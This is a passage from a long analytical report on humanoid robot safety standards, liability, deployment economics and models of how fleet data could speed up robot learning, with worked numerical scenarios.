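or about 26 kilometres an hour. A real robot might fold at the knees, so its head would land more slowly, but anyone underneath would still have 129 kilograms fall on them.

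A category 0 stop cuts a machine's power immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has stopped safely. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes how Agility added a category 1 stop to an earlier version of Digit so that it could stop without falling. Melonee Wise, speaking as Agility's chief product officer, complained in a talk covered by Tech Briefs that humanoids lacked even a simple emergency stop button.

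According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Digit 5 moves away or stands still when it detects someone at a distance, and can crouch into a sitting position if they come very close. Crouching gives the robot less far to fall, but it requires working sensors, motors and a battery, so it won't help if a leg motor fails mid-step. The manufacturer has to either show that such faults are very rare or keep people out of the robot's reach.

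### The rules in December 2026

No finished international standard covers this kind of robot in a factory. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) limits its current standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, to places closed to the public. According to a proposal to ISO for a new standard, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of robots moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

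The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. It excludes robots used in homes and robots whose movement a remote operator fully controls. A second part will cover how to install the robots for particular jobs. Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 said the working group hoped to publish the first part around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. In September 2026, a committee was still reviewing the draft, and ISO's member countries had not yet voted on it.

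| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Current |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that need power to balance | Draft; publication planned for 2028 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition covers personal care robots; ISO has been working on a broader revision |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety of machines sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
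| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI with safety functions, among other uses | Machinery removed from the direct regime; replacement rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products | Deadline for national laws: 9 December 2026 |
| US R15.08 standards | Industrial mobile robots | Current; a part on users' duties appeared in 2026 |
| Chinese humanoid standards | Six areas, including perception and motion control | Approved; take effect on 1 April 2027 |

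ISO standards are voluntary, but Franklin points out that companies have little choice once customers or regulators demand certification. In *Humanoid robots*, McKinsey expects uncertainty to hold back widespread use until new standards are complete and governments have written them into regulations. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with much less work on standards.

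In the EU, the Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. The EU had planned to apply the AI Act's high-risk duties directly to machinery, but in July 2026 it decided that the two laws might overlap. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to the French occupational safety body EUROGIP.

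European trade unions object that workers could go without AI-specific protection until August 2028. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, they give the example of a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the unions argue that a standard can't create a protection missing from the law. The gap is only partial, because the Machinery Regulation already requires an independent assessment when a machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function.

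The United States relies more on general workplace law, voluntary standards and testing laboratories. ANSI, which coordinates American standards, lists separate parts of R15.08 for the robot and for the company using it. Agility Robotics reports that a laboratory recognised by the federal workplace safety agency approved its Digit robot on one customer's production line. If every new site needs its own approval, that will take longer than copying a control policy to another robot.

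China is writing rules for humanoids while it expands their use. Six national standards for humanoids cover subjects from general requirements to simulation tests, and the one for perception is a recommendation, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the government has also proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028.

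### What a fence does to the data

The simplest way to use an unproven robot safely is to keep people away from it, but this removes much of the variety from its work. A robot behind plexiglass doesn't have to pass someone carrying a ladder or wait while a colleague moves a trolley. Lam (2025) reports in *'Hardest-working' humanoid robot hits milestone after moving 100,000 warehouse totes* that Digit moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at one warehouse in Georgia. This is useful evidence about carrying bins, but Digit probably learned little from it about working in a crowd.

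Companies already have a commercial reason to constrain a robot's task, as Paxton argues, and fences add a legal and practical one. Fences also create a second cold-start problem, because a robot needs evidence of safe behaviour near people before it can leave the enclosure, but work inside provides little of that evidence. A partial solution would be to test the robot's person detection through the enclosure's clear walls, comparing its detections with where people actually walk.

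Other safety measures leave robots more room for varied work. Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a portable stop control and on systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). Hexagon Robotics' humanoid, Aeon, has wheels instead of legs but can still climb stairs. Legs make a humanoid less predictable and more dangerous near people than wheels do, according to Claims Journal.

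A fixed arm avoids the problem of falling. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its high-speed arm had received certification to work without fences, which the company calls the first of its kind. The arm detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed, so using AI doesn't automatically rule out work near people. A company that only needs parts moved across a bench might choose this arm over a humanoid, but the data from that work wouldn't help robots learn to walk through a factory.

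Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. It also recommends a physical emergency brake, which would have to include a safe way to lower a walking robot. Agility's Digit 5 has a separate safety controller, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

### Three million hours without a serious failure

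Suppose serious failures happen independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of having none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, a company needs enough failure-free hours that a robot with exactly that rate would get through them only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05,\qquad T=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3.0}{10^{-6}}=3{,}000{,}000\text{ hours}$$

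A robot that works 16 hours a day works 5,840 hours a year, so the test would take 514 robots one year. One serious failure would raise the total needed to about 4.7 million hours, and two would raise it to 6.3 million.

A good robot could easily fail this test through bad luck. If its true rate were one failure per three million hours, three times better than required, it would have only a 37% chance of finishing without a failure.

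Agility's Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, about 2% of the total, at nine customer sites. Even with no serious failures, those hours alone would only rule out a failure rate above about one per 21,700 hours. Earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so their hours are also weak evidence of how safely the robots work beside people.

A failure rate that seems low for 500 robots could be unacceptable for a million. At one serious failure per million hours, a million robots working 16 hours a day would have 5,840 serious failures a year. Cutting that to about 58 would require a rate 100 times lower, and proving that rate would take 300 million failure-free hours. A million robots could work that many hours in under three weeks, but they would have to be allowed to work before the rate was proven.

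Certification doesn't normally require running 514 arms for a year. The Mantis arm's safety functions are rated performance level d, which corresponds to between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 10 million. Engineers can estimate this rate from the known reliability of the parts, the use of backup parts and the system's ability to detect its own faults.

This works well for switches and brakes, but less well for a neural network that recognises people. The network can fail even when no part is broken, for example by missing someone kneeling behind a pallet in poor light. Simulations and staged tests can cover many such cases, but field experience is the best check on whether the developers thought of the right ones. NVIDIA, which supplies Digit's safety computer, plans to inspect the robot's safety software and AI components with Agility before an outside body gives final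 certification.

### When retraining reopens the proof

Three million safe hours with one policy don't prove that the next policy is safe. Ambi has updated its models every month. A company that did the same with a walking robot's policy would need 6,250 robots, each working 16 hours a day, to collect three million hours between updates. It could reuse some evidence from the previous version, but would have to show that retraining hadn't affected how the robot behaves near people.

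Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit argues that robots become trustworthy by learning from every unexpected situation and failure. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), he puts humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in building the systems for this. His company has a commercial interest in that view, but the argument is sensible, since a manufacturer that learns of a dangerous mistake should correct it. However, each correction also changes a product that has already been tested.

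A separate safety controller helps because engineers can leave it unchanged while they retrain the policy. But the number of accidents also depends on how often the controller has to step in. Suppose a robot comes close to people ten times an hour and the controller misses one encounter in 10 million, or one per million hours. If a new policy sends the robot into a busier aisle with 100 encounters an hour, the same controller will miss ten per million hours.

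EU law doesn't treat every update as a new machine. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan the change.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

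Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again.

An update that improves how a robot folds towels would probably not require a new safety assessment. An unplanned update that let the robot walk twice as fast might require one, if the safety controller then needed new sensors to protect people. A manufacturer can avoid some repeat assessments by deciding in advance which speeds, loads and locations future policies may use, and testing the robot across that whole range.

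The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. It exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment (text with the latest amendments in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission doesn't have to copy this exemption into machinery law, but the Machinery Regulation's own definition already leaves out planned changes.

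Both laws make it easier to improve a robot's existing work than to give it a completely new kind of job. A fleet that packs boxes could learn to do it better within limits set in advance, but moving it to repairing machinery would probably require a new assessment, because the tools and hazards are different.

### Who pays when a robot hurts someone

Under the new EU Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects from updates they control, and courts can consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning. If technical complexity makes a defect extremely hard to prove, a court may presume one when it is likely.

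The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so a factory would have to rely on its contract or other laws if a robot wrecked a machine. The Oxford Martin School article argues that product liability and consumer laws remain untested for AI robots, and that commercial pressure will favour fast deployment until regulators clarify who is liable.

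Uncertainty about its safety can also make a robot too expensive to insure. Suppose a serious accident costs $1 million. At one accident per million hours, the expected cost is $1 for each hour the robot works. But an insurer that relied only on 65,000 accident-free hours and charged for the worst rate it couldn't rule out would charge $46 an hour, even if the robot were perfectly safe.

### Would a customer save money?

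Digit 5 costs about $200,000 to buy or $8,500 a month on a long lease, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). The purchase price equals about two years of rent, before repairs. Let $w$ be the hourly cost of a worker, $H$ the hours a robot works each month, $s$ its speed compared with a person, and $h$ the hours of human help needed for each robot-hour. Leasing pays if

$$wH(s-h)\ge 8{,}500$$

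The table uses $30 an hour for labour, the same figure as Binder.

| Robot's working time | Hours a month | Rent per hour | Lowest $s-h$ that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-hour shift, 22 days a month | 176 | $48 | 1.61 |
| Two 8-hour shifts, 22 days a month | 352 | $24 | 0.80 |
| 20 hours a day, every day | 608 | $14 | 0.47 |

A robot that works at 60% of a person's speed and needs six minutes of help an hour has an $s-h$ of 0.5, so it saves a little money in a warehouse that runs almost continuously. To save money in a warehouse with one shift, it would have to be much faster than the person it replaced. Agility says Digit 5 can work more than 20 hours a day because it charges in nine minutes, but customers also need enough suitable work to fill those hours. Setup, insurance and breakdowns would raise the required speed further.

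This partly explains why companies want robots that can switch jobs. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), Hexagon's president, Arnaud Robert, says a large fleet should move around a factory as demand changes. Hexagon judges its robots mainly by how long each job takes and how often a person has to intervene, roughly $s$ and $h$. A robot with several jobs would also collect more varied data, but each new job would bring its own hazards.

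### Paid work is still small

Agility has some of the best evidence of robots doing paid work. Digit began regular commercial service at a GXO warehouse in 2024. But Digit's 65,000 hours of work are only what 11 robots would do in a year at 16 hours a day. In 2025, the company had about $1.8 million in revenue and an operating loss of $140 million. At Digit 5's rental price, that revenue equals a year's rent for about 18 robots.

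Customers have ordered much more for future delivery. Quartz (2026) reports more than $300 million in multi-year orders for Digit 5, enough to buy about 1,500 robots at the purchase price. Agility plans to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027 and start general sales by the end of that year. The orders therefore show that customers want a robot that can work without a cage, but they don't yet show whether customers are satisfied with one in use.

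Repeat orders would be better evidence, because those customers would already know how much help the robots need. Manufacturers publish little about repeat orders. The parts maker Schaeffler has used Digit and has a plan with Hexagon that could eventually reach 1,000 Aeon robots. But Schaeffler isn't a typical customer. In October 2026 it opened a factory in China that makes and trains humanoids, so it has other reasons to support the technology.

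Investors are spending far more on humanoid robots than customers are. Venture capital firms put nearly $12 billion into humanoid companies in the first eleven months of 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Smart Analytics Global expects manufacturers to ship 60,000 humanoids in 2026. At an average price of $50,000, sales would come to $3 billion, and the actual average is probably lower because many of the robots are small, cheap models.

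This money can pay for robots that work at a loss, but investors could stop funding them before they become profitable. Andrei Danescu, whose company Dexory makes warehouse-scanning robots, told Lichtenberg that a demonstration is easy to put together and that the real test is whether robots keep working for a year or two across a hundred sites.

### Would other countries deploy the robots anyway?

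The EU's changes to the AI Act offer some support for Binder's argument that restrictions in one place would move robots elsewhere. The trade unions say parts of the machinery industry lobbied for the changes, and that lawmakers wanted to make Europe more competitive. Digit 5 is also due to go on sale before ISO finishes its standard, so at least one company in the United States isn't waiting for complete international rules.

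China is a more direct test of Binder's prediction that a rival would go ahead, and its policy fits that prediction. Chinese companies already make nearly all the world's humanoids, and the government is pushing for wider use. In June 2026, two state bodies launched a programme to have humanoids working regularly in representative settings by the end of the year, with the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000, according to Xinhua.

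Many of the humanoids that customers already have are probably idle. Xinhua reports that dust and reflections can confuse the robots' sensors and continuous work strains their parts. Looser rules don't solve these problems. The Chinese programme also includes validation, since a state that wants productive factories has its own reasons to test the machines.

A permissive country could still strengthen the feedback loop between deployment, data and manufacturing by letting robots gather varied experience sooner. Some of the data could also help elsewhere, if other governments allowed imports of the robots or their control policies. The US import ban on some Chinese humanoids is one obstacle, and Agility notes in *Built for the Real World* that legal requirements differ between markets.

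The same experience could provide part of the safety case in countries with stricter rules. If 514 robots worked beside people in Chinese warehouses for a year without a serious failure, regulators and insurers in Germany would have much better evidence than they have now. They would still need to know whether the robots ran the same control policy and would face the same hazards in German warehouses.

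## A growth model of the whole loop, with numbers

A robot fleet can grow quickly while its skills barely improve, or learn quickly while manufacturing lags. The outcome depends on how the links in the deployment-data flywheel interact. Economists have modelled parts of this loop, but mostly for software companies or the whole economy.

### Published models of data feedback

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, describe a firm that has to keep guessing the best way to make its product. Every sale provides data, more data makes the guesses more accurate, and a better product sells more. In a simple version of the model, the expected quality of the product is

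$$\bar A-\frac{1}{\Omega}-\sigma^2$$

where $\bar A$ is the best possible quality, $\Omega$ is how precisely the firm can predict, and $\sigma^2$ is the loss from randomness that no data can remove. Raising $\Omega$ from 1 to 2 improves quality by 0.5, but raising it from 10 to 11 improves it by only 0.009.

A new firm in this model can get stuck. Its product is poor, so it sells little and collects little data, which keeps the product poor. It may have to sell at a loss for a while to get the data it needs, which Farboodi and Veldkamp compare to Amazon's early losses of $2.8 billion. The trap is weaker if every firm starts without data, because good products are then scarce and fetch high prices. This helps robot makers less, because their customers can usually hire people instead.

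In the model, data alone can't sustain long-run growth, because prediction errors can't fall below zero. Once a robot folds every towel correctly, more data can't help it fold them any better. Growth can continue if firms also use data for research, with each improvement building on the last. For example, data that helped engineers design a better robot hand might lead to lasting growth.

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two companies whose products improve with customer data, up to a limit. The company with more data usually has the advantage, but a rival whose product can eventually improve more may be willing to sell below cost until it catches up. A newcomer with a better learning algorithm could therefore overtake the owner of a larger fleet. The number of customers in the model is fixed, so it can't show whether better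 robots would enlarge the market.

Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning that helps every customer from learning that helps only one. A robot that learns to grip wet plates could pass the skill on to the whole fleet, but knowing where one family keeps its plates is useful only in that family's kitchen.

*Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) uses robots as its main example. Two firms buy robots, collect data from them, and then decide how many more to buy. The second purchase is proportional to how productive the data has made each robot, so a 50% rise in productivity makes that purchase 50% larger. Pooling data makes both firms' robots more productive, but each firm still buys too few robots at first because it ignores the benefit to the other. If the firms sell to the same customers, pooling also lowers prices and may not be profitable.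 The model covers only two periods, too few to show whether the loop would keep going.

Forethought's work on feedback loops covers longer periods but discusses data less. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe AI improving its own software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. Training a new AI model takes about three months, producing a new generation of chips takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years. Progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output. They think the chip-production loop has about an 80% chance of meeting this condition by itself, because twice as many robots could build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots would add to that. They don't treat robot data as a separate loop. They argue that AI companies can generate the data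 they need to automate software work, but that doesn't help much with a robot that must handle real objects.

### The closest model to the flywheel

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, come closest to modelling the whole flywheel. In their model, production creates data as a by-product, and the data makes machines more productive at each task:

$$\text{productivity}\propto D^{\eta},\qquad 0<\eta<1$$

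Here $D$ is the data for the task and $\eta$ sets how quickly the benefits of more data diminish. If $\eta$ is 0.3, doubling the data raises productivity by 23%. Firms automate a task once that is cheaper than employing people.

The result depends on whether the number of machines can grow. With a fixed number, automation is slow in the long run. In simulations where tasks complement one another, automation advances about as much between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10. If firms can invest in more machines, output becomes infinite in finite time. Machines produce data, the data makes machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines, so growth keeps speeding up.

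Infinite output is impossible, and the result relies on productivity rising without limit. Farboodi and colleagues base their formula on scaling laws and assume that productivity is the inverse of a model's error, which they call a substantial assumption. It overstates the gains for a robot. Cutting a robot's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would double its productivity under their formula, but the robot would complete only 0.5% more tasks. The improvement could still be very valuable if it made the robot acceptable to many new customers.

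In Farboodi and colleagues' model, data from one task can also help with others. If every task connects to every other through a chain of similar tasks, machines eventually do all of them. But strong connections within a few data-rich industries can delay automation elsewhere, because those industries become so productive that they attract most of the investment. Warehouse robots might similarly improve by sharing data for years before anyone found it worthwhile to build robots for repair work.

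Other papers discuss the loop in less detail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that growth caused by AI produces more data, which improves AI further. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives the example of industrial robots that send training data back to the AI models controlling them. Denain and Rivière expect data from capable robots to speed up progress only after many are at work, so they leave this effect out of their production estimates.

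None of these models includes every step from building a robot to putting it to work, collecting usable data, improving its skills and winning new orders. Farboodi and colleagues include most of these steps but treat robots as general-purpose capital, so a shortage of reducers or a wait for safety approval can't slow production or deployment in their model.

### How many robots it takes to cut failures tenfold

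A simple model can connect the missing steps. It is an illustration, not a published result, and follows robots doing one kind of work, such as packing boxes. Let $R$ be the number of robots at work, $h$ the hours each works in a year, and $u$ the share of those hours that yields useful data. If $D$ is the total of useful hours so far and $f$ is the failure rate, then

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=uhR,\qquad f=\left(\frac{D_0}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

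The constant $D_0$ is the amount of data at which the robot would always fail, and $\alpha$ is the scaling-law exponent.

Suppose first that the fleet grows exponentially for reasons unrelated to skill. A fleet that doubles every year works about as many hours in the latest year as in all previous years combined, so its total data soon grows in proportion to its size. Cutting failures tenfold takes $10^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data, so the number of fleet doublings is

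$$\frac{\log_2 10}{\alpha}\approx\frac{3.32}{\alpha}$$

A tenfold cut in the failure rate takes longer if robots learn only from their failures, because they fail less often as they improve. Useful data then arrives at a rate proportional to $Rf$, or $RD^{-\alpha}$. This makes $D^{1+\alpha}$ grow in proportion to $R$, and the number of doublings becomes $3.32(1+\alpha)/\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Doublings if all useful hours count equally | Growth of the fleet | Doublings if only failures count | Growth of the fleet |
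|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 10 times | 6.6 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 100 times | 10.0 | 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 2,150 times | 14.4 | 21,500 times |

With an exponent of 0.3, the middle of the plausible range, a fleet of 10,000 robots would have to grow to more than 21 million to cut failures tenfold if robots learn from all useful hours, and to 215 million if they learn only from failures. The second figure is probably too high, because the 96-robot phone-packaging experiment improved the policy by training on successful attempts.

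A low useful share $u$ only delays a growing fleet. If every hour is useful, robots working 16 hours a day (5,840 hours a year) would close Goldberg's gap of 876 million hours in

$$\frac{876{,}000{,}000}{5{,}840}=150{,}000\text{ robot-years}$$

If only one hour in a hundred is useful, it would take 15 million robot-years. A growing fleet makes up that factor of 100 in 6.6 doublings. The delay would be over three years if the fleet doubled every six months, and nearly nine if it doubled every 16 months.

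### When better robots find more customers

In a real flywheel, the fleet grows because the robots improve. Let $R_1$, $f_1$ and $D_1$ be the number of robots, the failure rate and the amount of data at the start, and suppose customers want

$$R=R_1\left(\frac{f_1}{f}\right)^{\beta}$$

robots. Here $\beta$ measures how strongly demand responds to reliability. If it is 1, halving the failure rate doubles the number of robots customers want, and if it is 2, the number quadruples. Combining this with the equations for data and failures gives

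$$\frac{dD}{dt}=uhR_1\left(\frac{D}{D_1}\right)^{\alpha\beta}$$

If $\alpha\beta$ is below 1, the data grows as a power of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If it equals 1, the data grows exponentially. If it is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last until factories can't keep up.

At the threshold, the failure rate keeps halving at a steady pace. When $\alpha$ is 0.3, each halving takes about ten times as much data, so it has to bring in about ten times as many robots, which requires a $\beta$ of 3.3. Davidson and colleagues use the same test for acceleration, since above the threshold, doubling the data more than doubles the rate at which new data arrives.

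The next table shows how long a tenfold cut in failures takes if $\alpha$ is 0.3, factories can supply any number of robots, and the first fleet would need a year to collect as much data as the developer already had.

| $\beta$ | Growth of the fleet by the end | Time for a tenfold cut in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2,150 years |
| 1 | 10 times | 306 years |
| 2 | 100 times | 51 years |
| 3.3 | 2,150 times | 7.7 years |
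| 5 | 100,000 times | 2 years |

Nobody appears to have measured $\beta$ for robots, but the cost of mistakes suggests what determines it. Suppose a robot saves 20 cents each time it attempts a task, before counting the cost of failures. At a 1% failure rate, it is worth using wherever a failure costs less than $20. At 0.5%, the limit rises to $40. If there are twice as many robot jobs where a failure costs less than $40 as where it costs less than $20, $\beta$ is 1. If there are ten times as many, $\beta$ is 3.3. Goldberg's plan to move from packages to harder work depends on how many more jobs become worth giving to robots as their failure rate falls.

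The real value of $\beta$ probably changes as robots improve. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, point out that when rare cases matter, as in self-driving cars, more accuracy may add little value until it is close to 100%, after which a small improvement can be worth a lot. So $\beta$ could be near zero while a robot's accuracy improves from 80% to 90%, jump when the robot becomes safe or cheap enough to use, and fall again once most of the customers it suits have one. The flywheel might therefore accelerate for a few years, but not indefinitely.

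### A slow, a middle and a fast case

Factories also limit the fleet. Suppose the fleet takes at least a fixed time to double, and the number of robots at work is the smaller of what customers want and what factories could have supplied. All three cases below start with 10,000 working robots, a 95% success rate and 500,000 useful hours of data, the size of the dataset behind GEN-1. The robots work 16 hours a day, and the goal is a 99.5% success rate. By the rule of thumb in *Moneyball for Physical AI*, companies can start using robots at 95%, and the robots become profitable at 99.5%.

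The values of $\alpha$ span the plausible range, and the values of $\beta$ are guesses. The useful shares range from one hour in a thousand, which a robot in an unchanging job might yield, to the 40% found for varied demonstrations. The doubling times come from the pace implied by Smart Analytics Global's forecast, Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of about a year, and the recent trend for humanoids.

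| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Useful share of hours | 0.1% | 4% | 40% |
| $\beta$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Shortest doubling time for the fleet | 16 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Useful hours needed for 99.5% success | 2.3 trillion | 1.1 billion | 83 million |
| What limits the fleet | Skill | Factories for four years, then skill | Factories |
| Time to reach 99.5% | Millions of years | 12 years | 15 months |
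| Robots at work by then | 100,000 | 1 million | 59,000 |

In the slow case, the first fleet would need more than eight years to match the data its developer started with. After ten years, the failure rate would have fallen only from 5% to 4.4%, and customers would want 13% more robots. Raising the useful share to 4% would lower the failure rate to 2.6% over the same period, still far from the goal.

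Building more factories wouldn't fix the slow case either. Even if the fleet doubled every 16 months regardless of demand, the robots would take about 32 years to reach 99.5%, and by then there would be 200 billion of them. A developer in this position would look for another way to teach them.

In the middle case, the failure rate after a year is 2.7% and customers want 34,000 robots, but factories have been able to supply only 20,000 in total. After four years, the failure rate has fallen to about 1.25%, and factories have caught up with demand at about 160,000 robots. From then on, they could build more than customers want. The fleet takes about three years on average to double, because each further improvement needs so much more data.

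In the fast case, the first fleet takes eight days to collect as much useful data as the developer started with. The robots reach 99.5% after 15 months, when there are 59,000 of them and customers would take 100 million. Better skills would still be useful, but they wouldn't put more robots to work until manufacturers built more factories. Denain and Rivière's production estimates describe this situation.

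The slow and fast cases are extreme because all the values are unfavourable in the slow case and favourable in the fast one. The slow case may also count repetition twice, in both its exponent and its useful share.

### What would stop data from being the limit?

The middle case best shows which changes matter, because factories and skill each limit the fleet at some point. Each row of the next table changes only one thing.

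| Change to the middle case | Time to reach 99.5% | What limits the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 years | Factories for four years, then skill |
| Factories can double the fleet every 6 months | 11.1 years | Factories for about a year, then skill |
| $\beta$ is 2.5 instead of 2 | 8.3 years | Factories |
| People record another 100 million useful hours a year | 6.9 years | Factories almost to the end |
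| Useful share is 13% instead of 4% | 6.6 years | Factories |
| $\alpha$ is 0.45 instead of 0.3 | 4.7 years | Factories |

Making factories twice as fast saves only a year, because customers soon have all the robots they want. Raising the useful share from 4% to 13% nearly halves the time. A company might do this by sending robots to more varied workplaces, or by having them occasionally make riskier choices, as Amazon did with its stowing robot.

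The improvement in $\alpha$ helps most. It would cut the data needed from 1.1 billion useful hours to 83 million, and it is well within the range researchers have measured. Whether data or manufacturing limits robots in the next decade could therefore depend on $\alpha$, an exponent nobody has yet measured for a large commercial fleet.

These changes keep skill from limiting the fleet only until it reaches 99.5%. In every row, $\alpha\beta$ is still below 1, so demand would eventually fall behind what factories could supply. Going from 99.5% to 99.95% would mean cutting failures another tenfold, which would take 2,150 times as much data with an $\alpha$ of 0.3. This would hardly matter for packing boxes if customers were happy with 99.5%, but it would matter for work in which a failure can injure someone.

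### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is data from other sources, which only one row of the last table includes. In the slow case, the first fleet yields 58,400 useful hours a year. Micro1 receives that much head-camera video in 11 days, and would need about three weeks if only half of it were usable. A company whose fleet yields so little data would do better to pay people for recordings. The extra 100 million hours a year in the middle case would cost $1.4 billion to $4.3 billion annually at Chinese prices for recordings made without a robot, if all of the data were useful. That many hours is also about 20 times what JD plans to collect each year.

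Better algorithms could have a similar effect. Suppose that each year developers find ways to halve the data needed for a given skill. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, failures would then fall tenfold in 11 years even if no new data arrived. If the fleet's data also doubled every year, the same fall would take five and a half years. Any long forecast for the flywheel is therefore doubtful, because the slower it turns, the more time researchers have to find a method that needs less data.

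On the other hand, there may be some failures that more data can't fix. For example, Amazon's cameras can't show how weight is distributed inside a package. If such failures made up 0.4 percentage points of the failure rate, data would have to reduce the rest from 4.6% to 0.1% to reach the same 99.5% goal. In the middle case, that would take about 350,000 times the starting data instead of 2,150 times, so adding a sensor would almost certainly be cheaper.

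Old data also loses value when engineers change the robots. Farboodi and Veldkamp note that accounting rules write off data over three years, or about 30% a year. If robot data lost value at that rate, the loss would set back a fleet that doubles every year by only about half a doubling, since most of its data would be recent. The setback would be larger for a fleet that had stopped growing, because its old data would eventually lose value as fast as new data added it.

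The model assumes that customers care only about reliability, but falling prices would attract buyers too. If robots became cheap enough for sales to keep up with factory output throughout, the middle case would take 8.3 years instead of 12.

Transfer between tasks matters more for an industrial explosion, which needs robots that can do many jobs. Suppose the fleet divides its time equally among 100 jobs. If experience in one is useless in the others, each job gets 1% of the data. If an hour spent on another job is worth a tenth of an hour on the job itself, each gets the equivalent of

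$$0.01+0.1\times0.99\approx0.11$$

or 11% of the total. Even weak transfer would therefore give every job 11 times as much data. With no transfer, each would be 6.6 doublings behind a fleet that did only one job.

Approval delays matter most when the rest of the loop is fast. If every new policy needs a year of safety checks, the robots at work are using a policy trained on last year's data. They fail about 23% more often than they would with the latest policy if the fleet's data doubles every year and $\alpha$ is 0.3, and 87% more often if the data doubles every six months and $\alpha$ is 0.45. A one-time wait of a year before the robots could start work would add little to the 12 years in the middle case, but it would extend the fast case from 15 months to 27.
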